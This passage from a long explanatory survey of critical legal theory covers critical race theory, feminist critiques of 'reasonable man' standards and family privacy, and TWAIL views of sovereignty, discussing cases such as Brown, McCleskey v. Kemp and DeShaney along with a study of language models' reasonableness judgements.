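Williams's and Crenshaw's arguments against giving up rights seem persuasive to me, but Tushnet's point about shopping centres still holds. A right is more useful to a movement that can also march, strike or vote than to one that can only go to court.

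### Can law be both open and biased?

CLS scholars said both that legal arguments could support either side and that law favours the powerful. If the rules allow any result, it is hard to see how they can favour anyone. Hay's account makes the problem worse, because a rule settles the case when a prosecution fails over the word "farmer", and courts can't impress people by obeying rules that never require anything.

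One reply is that the bias comes from the judges. Suppose the law leaves 100 eviction disputes completely open, and judges who used to work for landlords decide 80 of them for the landlord. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that the rules themselves encode power, since new judges could split the same disputes evenly under the same law.

A more plausible reply is that law is *underdeterminate*: it rules out some results and leaves others open. Suppose the rules settle 60 of the 100 disputes, 50 of them for the landlord, and judges decide 30 of the other 40 for the landlord, so landlords again win 80. If new judges split the open cases evenly, landlords will still win 70, and only a change in the rules could reduce that much further. Moyn quotes the feminist scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who had this kind of settled disadvantage in mind when she wrote that for some people law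 is "all too determinate".

### Law and political economy

CLS had faded as a movement by the 1990s, but some of its concerns returned after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The law and political economy movement started a website in 2017, published a manifesto in 2020, and has 31 student groups by Moyn's count. It studies how law creates markets and distributes power within them. It starts from a position close to Robert Hale's argument that no market is free of state coercion, and it treats race and gender as part of the economy from the outset.

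Moyn admires CLS but thinks it lacks a theory of how law serves the powerful. He thinks Morton Horwitz's history of American law tied law too closely to economic interests. In Horwitz's account, judges in the early nineteenth century changed the rules to suit business, then presented the new rules as neutral logic. Gordon and his followers, in Moyn's view, made the opposite mistake and made legal history look like a series of accidents. Moyn prefers Unger's position between them, in which domination is real and persistent but the law could have served it in several ways, some of them less harmful.

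The Marxist legal scholar Jeremy Kessler tried to bring Marxism back into American legal theory, and Moyn's essay was the main target of his criticism. In *Marxism as a Rallying Cry* (2024), Moyn welcomed the attempt but disputed parts of it. He had already argued that current Marxists leave so much room for interpretation and choice that they end up close to CLS.

Moyn's middle position fits the evidence about courts better than either extreme, but it is harder to refute. He can explain a ruling that helps landlords by saying that law serves the powerful, and one that helps tenants by saying that law is underdeterminate. He concedes that CLS never produced the theory of law as ideology that it called for, and that nobody has built one since. Researchers could test part of his account by asking lawyers, before a court decides, which results the rules allow. If judges sided with landlords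 much more often than with tenants when the rules allowed either result, that would be evidence of a bias that the rules alone don't explain.

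## How can law that never mentions race preserve racial hierarchy?

Most American laws no longer mention race, yet Black Americans still have much less wealth than white Americans and are much more likely to go to prison. Critical race theory (CRT) is the study of how law maintains this kind of hierarchy. Several of its founders had disagreed with CLS, as Crenshaw and Williams did when they defended rights, but they shared its suspicion that rules that look fair can protect an unfair arrangement. They also doubted the usual explanation of why courts had turned against openly racist laws.

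### Why segregation ended when it did

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. Black families had been challenging segregated schools for a hundred years, and courts had told states only to make the separate schools equal. Bell (1980), a Harvard law professor who had fought school cases as a civil rights lawyer, explained the change in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* with a principle he called *interest convergence*. He argued that courts accommodate Black people's interest in equality only when it converges with the interests of whites, and that they will not grant an effective remedy that threatens the status of middle- and upper-class whites.

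Bell thought that by 1954 white policymakers had several reasons to want segregation to end. It embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union for allies in Asia and Africa. It angered Black veterans, who had come home from the Second World War to discrimination and violence. Some whites also thought the South could not industrialise while it defended segregation. Bell accepted that other whites opposed segregation on moral grounds, but thought there were too few of them to end it. Poorer whites, who feared losing control of their schools, felt the white elite had betrayed them.

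Bell thought the interests of Black and white people had diverged again by the 1970s. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Court limited judges' power to combine a mainly Black city's schools with those of its white suburbs, and praised local control of education. Bell concluded that Black families might do better to demand good schools, including all-Black ones, than racial balance.

The historian Mary Dudziak found documents that support the foreign policy part of this account. Her paper *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) quotes the Justice Department's December 1952 brief in *Brown*, which argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The brief devoted nearly two pages to a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who warned that hostility was growing even among friendly peoples. Within an hour of the decision, the government's Voice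 of America radio broadcast the news to Eastern Europe. Dudziak concluded from State Department records that officials took the problem seriously and were not just looking for a useful argument. But they needed a statement of principle more than integrated classrooms, and Dudziak notes that this fits the Court's second *Brown* decision, in 1955, which delayed enforcement.

These documents explain why the Truman administration wanted segregation to end, but not why nine justices voted against it, and Dudziak expressly declines to argue that the Cold War determined their votes. The Cold War also gave some people a reason to defend segregation. *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver, 2022) argues that many segregationists sincerely saw integration as a product of communist-style central government that would create discord at home. If white Americans drew opposite conclusions from the same foreign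 threat, the threat alone can't explain the Court's decision.

### Could interest convergence be wrong?

Justin Driver had already criticised Bell in a 2011 article, "Rethinking the Interest-Convergence Thesis". He argued that "white interests" and "Black interests" are too vague to explain much, because neither group wants only one thing. White people might include a factory owner who hopes to attract investment to Alabama and a parent who wants an all-white school. The legal scholar Aziz Huq similarly asks what Bell counted as an interest. If the definition is loose enough, no result can refute the thesis. A scholar can explain a win for Black plaintiffs by searching through everything that millions of white people wanted until they find something the ruling served, and can explain a loss by saying that the interests had diverged.

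Driver also objected that the thesis leaves too little room for the choices of Black citizens and white judges. J. Waties Waring, a white federal judge in South Carolina, wrote in 1951 that segregation was itself inequality, and his neighbours shunned him until he left the state. Bell later denied, in *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision*, that he meant to belittle the civil rights lawyers' years of work. His thesis does leave some room for activists, since officials worried about Black anger partly because Black people were protesting. But if protesters can give white officials an interest in reform, a history that starts with that interest leaves out one of its causes.

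To test Bell's thesis, someone would have to list the relevant white interests before a decision and say whose interests count. Bell helped by specifying the middle and upper classes. The thesis would be wrong if a court gave Black people an effective remedy from which those whites expected to lose more than they gained, and kept it in force for years. Bell's own article contains a possible counterexample. In 1979, when he thought interests had already diverged, the Supreme Court upheld broad desegregation plans in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. Bell discounted these rulings because the majorities behind them were unstable. In 1991 the Court did make it easier for school districts to escape desegregation orders, which supports him, but twelve years is a long delay if white interests control the outcome.

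Most of the problems with Bell's principle come from the word "only". Dudziak's evidence supports a weaker and much more plausible claim, that reform comes sooner and lasts longer when powerful white people gain from it.

### An unequal start and a neutral rule

CRT scholars argue that *facially neutral law*, meaning rules whose text treats everyone alike, can preserve racial hierarchy. Suppose a town has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white households. For decades its laws kept Black families from buying homes, so when the town repeals them, 800 white households own their homes and only 200 Black households do. The council then gives every homeowner $500 a year and charges every household $250 a year to fund it. White households pay $250,000 and receive $400,000, while Black households pay $250,000 and receive $100,000. The scheme moves $150,000 a year from Black to white households without mentioning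 race.

If a Black tenant sues, the court will ask whether the council adopted the payment in order to harm Black people. The council only wanted to stop homeowners from leaving town, so she loses. The new rule widens the gap that the old laws created, but the court considers only what the council intended.

Cheryl Harris's "Whiteness as Property" (1993) tried to explain why courts take such gaps as given. It argued that American law had long treated being white as a kind of property. Being white protected people from slavery, and a white person could sue someone who falsely called them Black. Homer Plessy, who challenged segregated railway carriages and lost in 1896, argued that the railway had taken away his reputation of being white, and the Supreme Court was willing to assume that this reputation was property. Harris thought that courts kept protecting the expectations segregation had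 created, even after they stopped enforcing it. In 1977, for example, the Court upheld a trucking company's seniority system, although the system carried forward the effects of discrimination from before the Civil Rights Act.

One objection to treating whiteness as property is that nobody can sell it. Harris replied that the law recognises other property that the owner can't sell, such as a professional licence. Comparing whiteness to property describes well whose expectations courts have protected, but it explains less well why they protected them, because courts also protect seniority in workplaces where everyone is white.

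Alan Freeman's *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978) distinguishes two views of discrimination. From the *victim's perspective*, discrimination consists of conditions such as bad housing and a lack of jobs, and it ends when those conditions change. From the *perpetrator's perspective*, it consists of wrongful acts by particular people and ends when those acts stop. The tenant in the example still suffers from the old housing laws, but a court that takes the perpetrator's perspective will find that the present council did nothing wrong.

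Freeman thought the Supreme Court had mostly adopted the perpetrator's perspective, so it had to find a culprit before ordering a remedy. Everyone else could feel innocent and resent sharing the burden of the remedy. Freeman also argued that outlawing the worst acts makes the remaining inequality look like nobody's fault. This is a version of the legitimation thesis, and it also needs evidence about what people believe.

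### A police test in Washington

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976) made intent the constitutional standard. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to pass a vocabulary and reading test called Test 21. Between 1968 and 1971, 57 per cent of Black applicants and 13 per cent of white applicants failed it. An appeals court held that using the test violated the Constitution unless the police could prove that it adequately measured job performance.

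The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a law is not unconstitutional solely because it affects one race more than another, and it found no sign that the police, who were actively recruiting Black officers, meant to exclude them. Justice Byron White warned that a test based on effects could threaten many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws, because laws that burden the poor burden Black people more on average. A CRT scholar could reply that these unequal burdens are the problem. White's worry was still reasonable, since almost any sales tax would fail a strict test of equal effects.

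The U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to infer intent from all the facts, including a law's unequal effects. But in a 1979 sex discrimination case, it said lawmakers must have chosen a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A council that knows its payments will cost Black families $150,000 a year, and doesn't care, would pass this test. Lawmakers who want to harm Black people can also give other reasons. Eyer notes in *The New Jim Crow Is the Old Jim Crow* that segregationists often said they wanted good schools and safe neighbourhoods.

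### The Baldus study

In 1978 a Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white policeman during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Court imposed death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
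| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

These percentages could mislead if killings of white people more often involved robbery or other circumstances that juries punish severely. Baldus and his colleagues therefore collected data on about 230 factors and used statistical models to compare similar cases. In a model that allowed for 39 nonracial factors, killing a white person rather than a Black person multiplied the *odds* of a death sentence by 4.3. The Court described this as 4.3 times as likely, but odds differ from probability. If a defendant with a Black victim has a 10 per cent chance of a death sentence, the odds are one to nine. Multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives a chance of about 32 per cent, roughly three times as high. The defendant's race made little difference across the state. The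 victim's race mattered most in moderately severe cases, where prosecutors and juries had the most discretion.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell assumed that the study was statistically valid, but held that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had discriminated, and that a statewide pattern could not prove this. McCleskey also hadn't shown that Georgia's legislature passed or kept its death penalty because of the racial effect. Powell thought that juries and prosecutors needed discretion, and that legislatures were better able to weigh such evidence. He also worried that defendants would use similar statistics to challenge every kind of sentence, which Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called "a fear of too much justice". Powell later told his biographer that he would change his vote, but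 Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991.

The Court's test can fail most of the people it is supposed to protect. If 100 defendants with white victims each have the 32 per cent chance in the example, about 32 will be sentenced to death, compared with ten if their victims had been Black. Race accounts for about 22 of the 32 sentences, but nobody can say which 22, so all 32 defendants lose in court even though race put most of them on death row.

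### Five grams of crack

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking in 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda so that people can smoke it. In 2006 about 82 per cent of federal crack offenders were Black, compared with 27 per cent of powder offenders. Federal appeals courts upheld the ratio because defendants could not show that Congress had adopted it to harm Black people.

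Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, pointed out that 11 of the 21 Black members of the House had voted for the law, and that Black members had not called the ratio racially unfair. Some of them wanted Congress to act because crack was badly damaging Black neighbourhoods. This is good evidence that white legislators did not simply impose the ratio on unwilling Black ones, though Black members' support doesn't change who went to prison. It is weaker evidence that they favoured the ratio itself, since Congress rushed through a large bill and members had to vote on it as a whole.

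In 2010 Congress raised the threshold for crack to 28 grams, which reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1. A follower of Bell might attribute the reform to white taxpayers' interest in spending less on prisons, but would need evidence beyond the reform itself.

In 1991 Minnesota's supreme court applied a stricter test and struck down a state law that punished crack more severely than powder. About 97 per cent of the people charged with possessing crack were Black, and the state had not adequately justified the difference in penalties. The legislature responded by raising the penalties for powder, which shows that equal treatment can leave Black defendants no better off.

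### The critics of CRT

In a 1994 article, Kennedy doubted that harsh crack sentences harmed Black people as a group. He argued that most Black people obey the law, that many live near drug dealers, and that long sentences might protect them. The law professor David Cole replied that Kennedy separated offenders too sharply from everyone else, since imprisoning so many people also harms their families and neighbourhoods. Both effects are real, so whether the sentences harmed Black people as a group depends on how much crime the extra years in prison prevent.

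Kennedy's "Racial Critiques of Legal Academia" (1989) criticised Bell and other scholars who argued that minority academics brought a distinctive perspective which white academics ignored. Kennedy found too little evidence for this and objected to treating a writer's race as a sign of the work's quality. His critics replied that people learn from experience, as a Black customer does from being followed around a shop by the assistants. That seems right, but readers can judge what a writer knows from the work itself rather than from the writer's race.

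In *Beyond All Reason* (1997), Daniel Farber and Suzanna Sherry objected to critical race theorists' use of personal stories as evidence, because a true story may be untypical. They also attacked the claim that "merit" is just whatever powerful white people choose to reward. If that were so, they argued, the success of Jewish and Asian Americans would be hard to explain without suggesting that these groups had cheated or conspired.

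Richard Delgado, a founder of CRT, had answered an earlier version of the attack on stories by arguing that familiar stories also shape conventional legal scholarship, though people rarely notice them. This is a good reason to check both kinds of story, but it doesn't make either reliable. Farber and Sherry are right to reject the sweeping claim about merit, but a particular test may still measure the wrong thing. Test 21 could have measured vocabulary well and policing ability badly, whichever group scored highest. Their criticisms also don't apply to the Baldus study, which didn't depend on anyone's story.

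### Unequal effects after 2025

*Disparate-impact* law is closer to what Freeman calls the victim's perspective. It requires an employer to justify a practice that excludes one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

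In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to stop relying on disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Supporters argue that such liability pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), the order told agencies to give this enforcement low priority. It also told the attorney general to begin repealing or amending rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules on unequal effects.

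A president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The change to the Title VI rules on disparate impact matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce them. That left enforcement to the government, and the Justice Department has now rescinded its own disparate-impact rules.

Voting law has also moved back towards intent. The Supreme Court required proof of intent in 1980, and in 1982 Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act so that voters could challenge an electoral map because of its results. The American Constitution Society's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) reports that Black voters in Louisiana used Section 2 to challenge a map that gave them a majority in only one of six districts, although a third of the state's population was Black. The state then drew a second majority-Black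 district.

In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's new congressional map by six votes to three as an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that the Court also overhauled the framework judges had used for four decades to decide claims under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, making it significantly harder for voters to win. Section 2 remains law, though NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) concluded that the decision "all but guts" the act. The majority, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026), objected to giving race "any part in government decisionmaking". In her dissent, quoted by the political news site NOTUS, Justice Elena Kagan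 warned that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power".

Bell's followers may see the decision as a return to protecting white interests. But the justices divided by the party of the presidents who appointed them, so partisan interest could explain the vote equally well.

Legislators can use the same overlap between race and party to defend a map. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints that a map unfairly favours a party, and in 2024 it required voters who allege racial gerrymandering to separate the effect of race from that of party. In a state where nine out of ten Black voters support Democrats, legislators who break up a mostly Black district can say they were trying to weaken the Democrats. Even if that is true, Black voters in the district lose much of their power to choose a representative.

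## Are legal standards modelled on men's lives?

Feminist legal scholars have made two arguments about how laws that treat the sexes alike can still favour men. One concerns the parts of life that officials say they leave alone, above all the home. The other concerns the imaginary person, such as the "reasonable man", to whom courts compare real people. Suppose a man beats his wife for years, the police treat it as a private matter, and she eventually shoots him. The first argument is about the police's decision not to intervene, and the second is about how a jury should judge her fear.

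### Staying out of the family

Olsen (1985), in *The Myth of State Intervention in the Family*, argued that the state cannot stay out of family life, though most people think it should except to stop abuse. She adapted Robert Hale's argument about markets. Parents who dislike interference still expect the police to bring back a runaway child, and would be outraged if officials did nothing while neighbours took their ten-year-old on holiday without permission. To help them, officials must decide who counts as a parent and what happens when parents disagree, and those decisions affect who has power at home.

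Legal rules used to give husbands power over their wives. In early nineteenth-century America, a wife's wages belonged to her husband, and anyone who took her in after she ran away could be charged with harbouring her. If she took the children, he could usually get a court to order their return. Olsen found no sign that anyone called these rules intervention, though people would have called it intervention if a court had refused the order.

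Olsen also considered what real state neutrality toward families might involve. If the state enforced no law between relatives, a woman who shot her husband could defend herself against a murder charge by proving they were married. If it treated relatives as strangers, parents who sent a child to her room might be guilty of kidnapping. Hardly anyone wants either system, and both would still require political choices, such as who counts as family or what counts as assault.

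For centuries, English and American law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The usual authority was the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a wife consents to sex by marrying and can't withdraw that consent. Hale's claim is even less plausible than Locke's tacit consent, which ended when the traveller left the country. Many American states still had the exemption in 1985, when a South Dakota senator, whom Olsen quotes, called spousal rape laws "an absolute intrusion into family life". But rape was already a crime, and husbands escaped prosecution only because the law exempted them.

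### From discipline to privacy

*The Rule of Love* (Siegel 1996) showed how privacy replaced an older justification for wife beating. The common law let a husband give his wife "moderate correction", as he could his children and apprentices. By the 1870s, no American judge or treatise writer recognised this right. In *State v. Rhodes* (1868), a North Carolina man had whipped his wife three times with a switch about as thick as his finger. The trial court found him not guilty, ruling that a husband had the right to do this. The state's supreme court denied that he had any such right but upheld the verdict, reasoning that exposing family quarrels to the public would do more harm than "trifling violence".

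Wives who sued for damages met the same reasoning. In 1860 New York gave married women the right to sue for injuries as if they were single. A woman whose husband had beaten her sued under this law, and the trial court put her loss at $100. A higher court admitted that the words of the law might cover her claim, but rejected it on the grounds that such lawsuits would cause "perpetual domestic discord". In Maine in 1877, a woman alleged that her former husband had arranged for her to be abducted, put in irons and locked in an asylum. She lost for similar reasons. When Siegel wrote, nearly a fifth of American states still barred some or all suits between spouses over deliberate injuries.

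Siegel called this pattern *preservation through transformation*. Reformers discredit a rule, and lawmakers and judges then keep part of its effect under a more acceptable justification. Almost any incomplete reform could fit that description, but *Rhodes* is good evidence for the pattern, because the new immunity covered roughly the same beatings as the old right.

The criminal courts' record is more mixed. *Judicial Patriarchy and Domestic Violence* argues that judges harshly condemned wife beaters and sentenced them to fines, prison and whipping for failing to behave as husbands should. But it agrees that judges resisted wives' claims for damages. Siegel also found that wife beaters were prosecuted, though the authorities singled out Black and immigrant men. Judges may have been more willing to punish a husband themselves than to let his wife collect damages from him, which would fit both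 accounts.

### When the state fails to protect

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) depended on the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In March 1984 Randy DeShaney beat his four-year-old son Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. For months a county social worker had visited the home and recorded suspicious injuries, but had done nothing more. Six of the nine justices held that the Constitution stops the state from taking away people's liberty without due process, but does not require it to protect them from each other. They found that the state had played no part in creating the danger.

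One court had given DeShaney custody when he divorced, and another had returned Joshua to him after a hospital doctor suspected abuse. A neighbour who took the boy away to protect him would have risked prosecution. Olsen's argument therefore makes it hard to call the state a bystander, but it doesn't establish that judges should make the county pay. The majority thought voters and legislatures should decide how much protection to provide.

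Colorado's legislature had made such a decision when it told the police, by statute, to enforce domestic restraining orders. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of an order. She contacted the police repeatedly that night, but they made little effort to find him, and he killed the girls. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced, partly because the police traditionally have discretion even when a statute uses the word "shall".

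Some of the criticism came from libertarians. Pilon's *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales*, a commentary on the case, starts from the idea that people gave up most of their right to enforce the law themselves and asked the state to do it for them. Gonzales had kept her side of that bargain by going to court and calling the police.

The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defended a private sphere in "Feminism and the Public/Private Distinction" (1992). She agreed that people had used privacy to excuse abuse, but thought feminists should attack those excuses and keep the distinction. The state is involved when it defines marriage and when it sends an officer into a bedroom, but the second is much worse to live with. Women also need privacy, for example when they use contraception. Olsen acknowledged that a poor mother who fears losing her children experiences state intervention as real. Olsen showed that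 the state always helps to shape families, but Gavison seems right that it can still supervise them too closely.

### The reasonable man

Catharine MacKinnon argued that the state is male in its point of view, so even officials who apply the law evenly may favour men. In a 1983 article, she wrote that "the law sees and treats women the way men see and treat women". Rape was one of her main examples. If guilt depends on whether the man thought the woman consented, a man who pays no attention to what women want has a better defence than one who does. In 1975 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an honest belief in consent was a defence however unreasonable it was. Parliament changed the law in 2003 to require a reasonable belief, which leaves juries to decide what a reasonable person would have believed.

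Courts have also long judged killings by the standard of a reasonable man. Under the defence of *provocation*, a killer was guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if he suddenly lost control after something that might have made a reasonable man do the same. The standard example was a husband who found his wife in bed with another man. The defence was less useful to a woman who feared a stronger husband and waited until he was asleep to kill him. In 2010 England replaced it with a defence that doesn't require the loss of control to be sudden and doesn't accept infidelity alone as a trigger.

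Self-defence usually requires a reasonable fear of immediate harm and a proportionate response. Yvonne Wanrow, who was 5 feet 4 inches tall and had a broken leg, shot a large, drunk man who she believed was a child molester. In 1977 Washington State's supreme court overturned her murder conviction, partly because the jury instructions used "he" throughout and suggested that jurors should judge her as if she were a man fighting another man.

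Rewording a legal standard may not help if judges don't let jurors apply it. In a 1991 study of appeal cases about battered women who had killed, Holly Maguigan found that about three-quarters of the killings happened during a confrontation, which ordinary self-defence rules could cover. She thought the main problem was trial judges misapplying those rules.

### A worker who is never pregnant

MacKinnon also argued that employers design jobs around men's bodies and careers. Suppose a firm hires 100 men and 100 women, and promotes everyone who takes no more than three months off in ten years. If 10 of the men and 60 of the women take longer, mostly to have children or care for relatives, the firm will promote 90 men and 40 women. *Masking Dependency* argues that dependants need care, that women bear most of the burden of providing it, and that talk of the traditional family hides this burden.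 In this example, the firm benefits from fathers' uninterrupted careers without paying the people who look after their children.

In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance scheme that did not cover normal pregnancy. It reasoned that the scheme divided people into pregnant women and "nonpregnant persons", and that the second group included women. Two years later it applied similar reasoning to private employers. In 1978 Congress changed the law to treat pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination.

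Feminists disagreed about whether women should ask for the same treatment as men or for rules that reflected how they differed from men. California required employers to give women up to four months' leave when pregnancy left them unable to work, even if other workers got none. When a bank challenged this law, some feminist groups argued that employers should have to offer the same leave to all workers with disabilities, because employers had often used women's special needs as a reason not to hire women. Others thought that equal treatment under rules made for men wasn't equality. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987.

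MacKinnon thought both sides still used men as the measure, since one asked for what men had and the other asked for exceptions to it. She wanted courts to ask whether a rule helped keep women subordinate. Her test better identifies what is wrong with the promotion rule, but it's harder to apply. Pregnancy leave, for example, could help women keep their jobs but make some employers less willing to hire them, and a judge would have to weigh these effects.

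### Would a reasonable woman decide differently?

Kerry Ellison worked for the federal tax service in California, where a colleague she hardly knew sent her notes and then a long letter about his feelings for her. A trial judge called this trivial. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed and held that judges should take the viewpoint of a reasonable woman. It reasoned that women have more cause to fear sexual assault, so they may feel threatened by attention that a man would consider harmless.

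In a 2001 meta-analysis, Maria Rotundo and two colleagues combined 62 studies of how men and women judge harassment. Women saw more behaviour as harassment than men did, but the average gap was only 0.30 standard deviations. If half of men called a comment harassment, about 62 per cent of women would, assuming judgments follow a bell curve. The gap was wider for pressure to go on dates, which was close to what Ellison faced, than for demands for sex backed by threats. In an earlier meta-analysis, Jeremy Blumenthal also found a fairly small difference, and he suggested that courts should consider the harasser's rank.

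The wording of the standard seems to matter even less. Barbara Gutek and colleagues found in several experiments that telling people to think of a reasonable woman rather than a reasonable person had little effect. A 2004 study of federal court decisions found only a weak link between the reasonable woman standard and wins for plaintiffs. Jurors probably rely on their own sense of what is reasonable, whatever the judge calls it. The Supreme Court adopted "reasonable person" in a 1993 harassment case.

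Researchers have begun to ask language models what is reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used models to reproduce three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, and suggested that such a tool might become "a dictionary for reasonableness judgments". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, examined whose judgements the models reproduce. They asked 26 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the number of inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them, and compared the answers with those of about 250 people.

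The models and the people gave similar answers about inappropriate comments. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to men's than to women's. If one set of answers were picked at random from each sex, the men's set would be closer to the models' about 53% of the time. The gaps by race and education were more than twice as large, and the models' answers were closer to those of white people and graduates. These gaps may partly reflect how much people in each group disagreed among themselves, although comparing the groups' median answers showed the same pattern.

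Some of the models' answers were far from most people's. The median person would let the government hold an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People wanted carmakers to spend 15 per cent of profits on extra safety features, but the models' figure was 5 per cent. The models' answers also varied less, and were nearly always 24 hours for the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. A court that used the models to find out what is reasonable would miss much of the disagreement that the decision in *Ellison* depended on.

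### Which women?

In "Race and Essentialism in Feminist Legal Theory" (1990), Angela Harris objected that MacKinnon and others wrote as if all women shared one experience, usually that of white women. MacKinnon treated rape as central to men's power over women. Harris replied that under slavery the law did not treat the rape of a Black woman as a crime, and that white people later used false accusations of rape to justify lynching Black men. Black women therefore had reason both to want the law's protection and to fear how officials would use it.

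Siegel's history supports this. In 1901 Alabama's new constitution took the vote away from men convicted of wife beating, and the provision's drafter estimated that this crime alone would disqualify 60 per cent of Black voters. A Black woman who reported her husband risked helping white officials keep Black people out of politics. A reasonable woman standard could repeat the mistake if jurors imagine only one kind of woman.

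### Has reform worked?

Liberals reply that ordinary reform has removed many of these rules. By 1993 every American state had made marital rape a crime in at least some circumstances. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, the rate of violence between partners fell by 64 per cent between 1994 and 2010. But other violent crime fell by about as much, so new domestic violence laws may not have caused most of the decline.

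Worldwide, women have more economic rights on paper than in practice. The World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026) reports average scores for 190 economies, on a scale from 0 to 100: 67 for the laws, 53 for their enforcement and 47 for the policies and services that put them into practice. Over two years, 68 economies passed 113 reforms that helped women, so the liberals are right that legislatures can change these laws.

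The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026) describes its enforcement score as experts' perceptions of enforcement, so the 14-point gap between that score and the score for laws isn't a count of broken rules. Results are especially poor for safety from violence, where the World Bank estimates that countries have only a third of the laws they need and that enforcement fails 80 per cent of the time. Fewer than half of the economies have laws that give families financial or tax support for childcare.

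A country can also improve its score while leaving the old division of work in place. Egypt improved its legal score more than any other country over those two years. It required equal pay, raised mothers' paid leave from 90 days to 120 and introduced one day of paid leave for fathers. Egyptian employers therefore still have good reason to expect new mothers to be away from work far longer than new fathers.

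## Does international law escape these objections?

People who think a national law is unjust often appeal to international human rights law, which is supposed to apply whatever a country's rulers want. Opponents of apartheid, for example, could say that the segregation required by South Africa's statutes violated the UN's human rights declaration. Some researchers want to align AI systems with human rights law for the same reason. If power has distorted each country's own law, rules that many countries agreed on might avoid that distortion.

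International law consists mainly of treaties and custom (practices that states accept as binding). On the usual view, its rules bind only the states that have consented to them, so consent matters even more than it does in national law. Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) movement, who study the colonial origins and unequal effects of international law, doubt that it escapes these objections.

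### Deciding who was sovereign

In *The Evolution of International Law*, Anghie argues that lawyers formed the idea of sovereignty partly by deciding which peoples weren't sovereign. In the standard history, by contrast, European states worked out the idea among themselves in 1648 and later extended it to everyone else.

Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, argued that the Indians of the Americas could reason and were therefore bound by natural law, as Spaniards were. He thought natural law gave everyone a right to travel and trade, though only the Spanish had ships off the other's coast. He reasoned that if the Indians kept the Spanish out, they committed an act of war, and Spain could fight back and take their land.

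Nineteenth-century lawyers held that international law came from the consent of sovereign states, but they counted only "civilised" states as sovereign. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody codified the criteria, and in practice the standard was whatever form of government prevailed in Europe. A society that failed it had no legal standing to object to being conquered. Yet when a European power wanted a chief to sign away his territory, its lawyers treated him as having enough sovereignty to do so.

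Siam was never a colony, but an 1855 treaty with Britain capped its import duties at 3 per cent and put British subjects there under a British consul's court. Japan escaped similar treaties in 1899, after rewriting its laws to follow European models. By then it had imposed its own unequal treaty on Korea.

This is strong evidence about nineteenth-century law, because the lawyers wrote the distinction down. Anghie also claims that the pattern continues. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under mainly British and French supervision, supposedly to prepare some of them for self-government. A British official wanted an Arab administration in Iraq that Britain could "safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves". Anghie sees the same pattern in the World Bank's later demands for "good governance" and in George W. Bush's case for invading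 Iraq.

The Iraqi mandate fits the argument well, but a resemblance between Vitoria's arguments and Bush's doesn't show that one led to the other. The former colonies also used sovereignty to argue for bans on conquest and interference, so a doctrine once used to excuse empire can also protect empire's victims. Whether international law still favours the powerful depends on how its present rules work.

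### A programme with several versions

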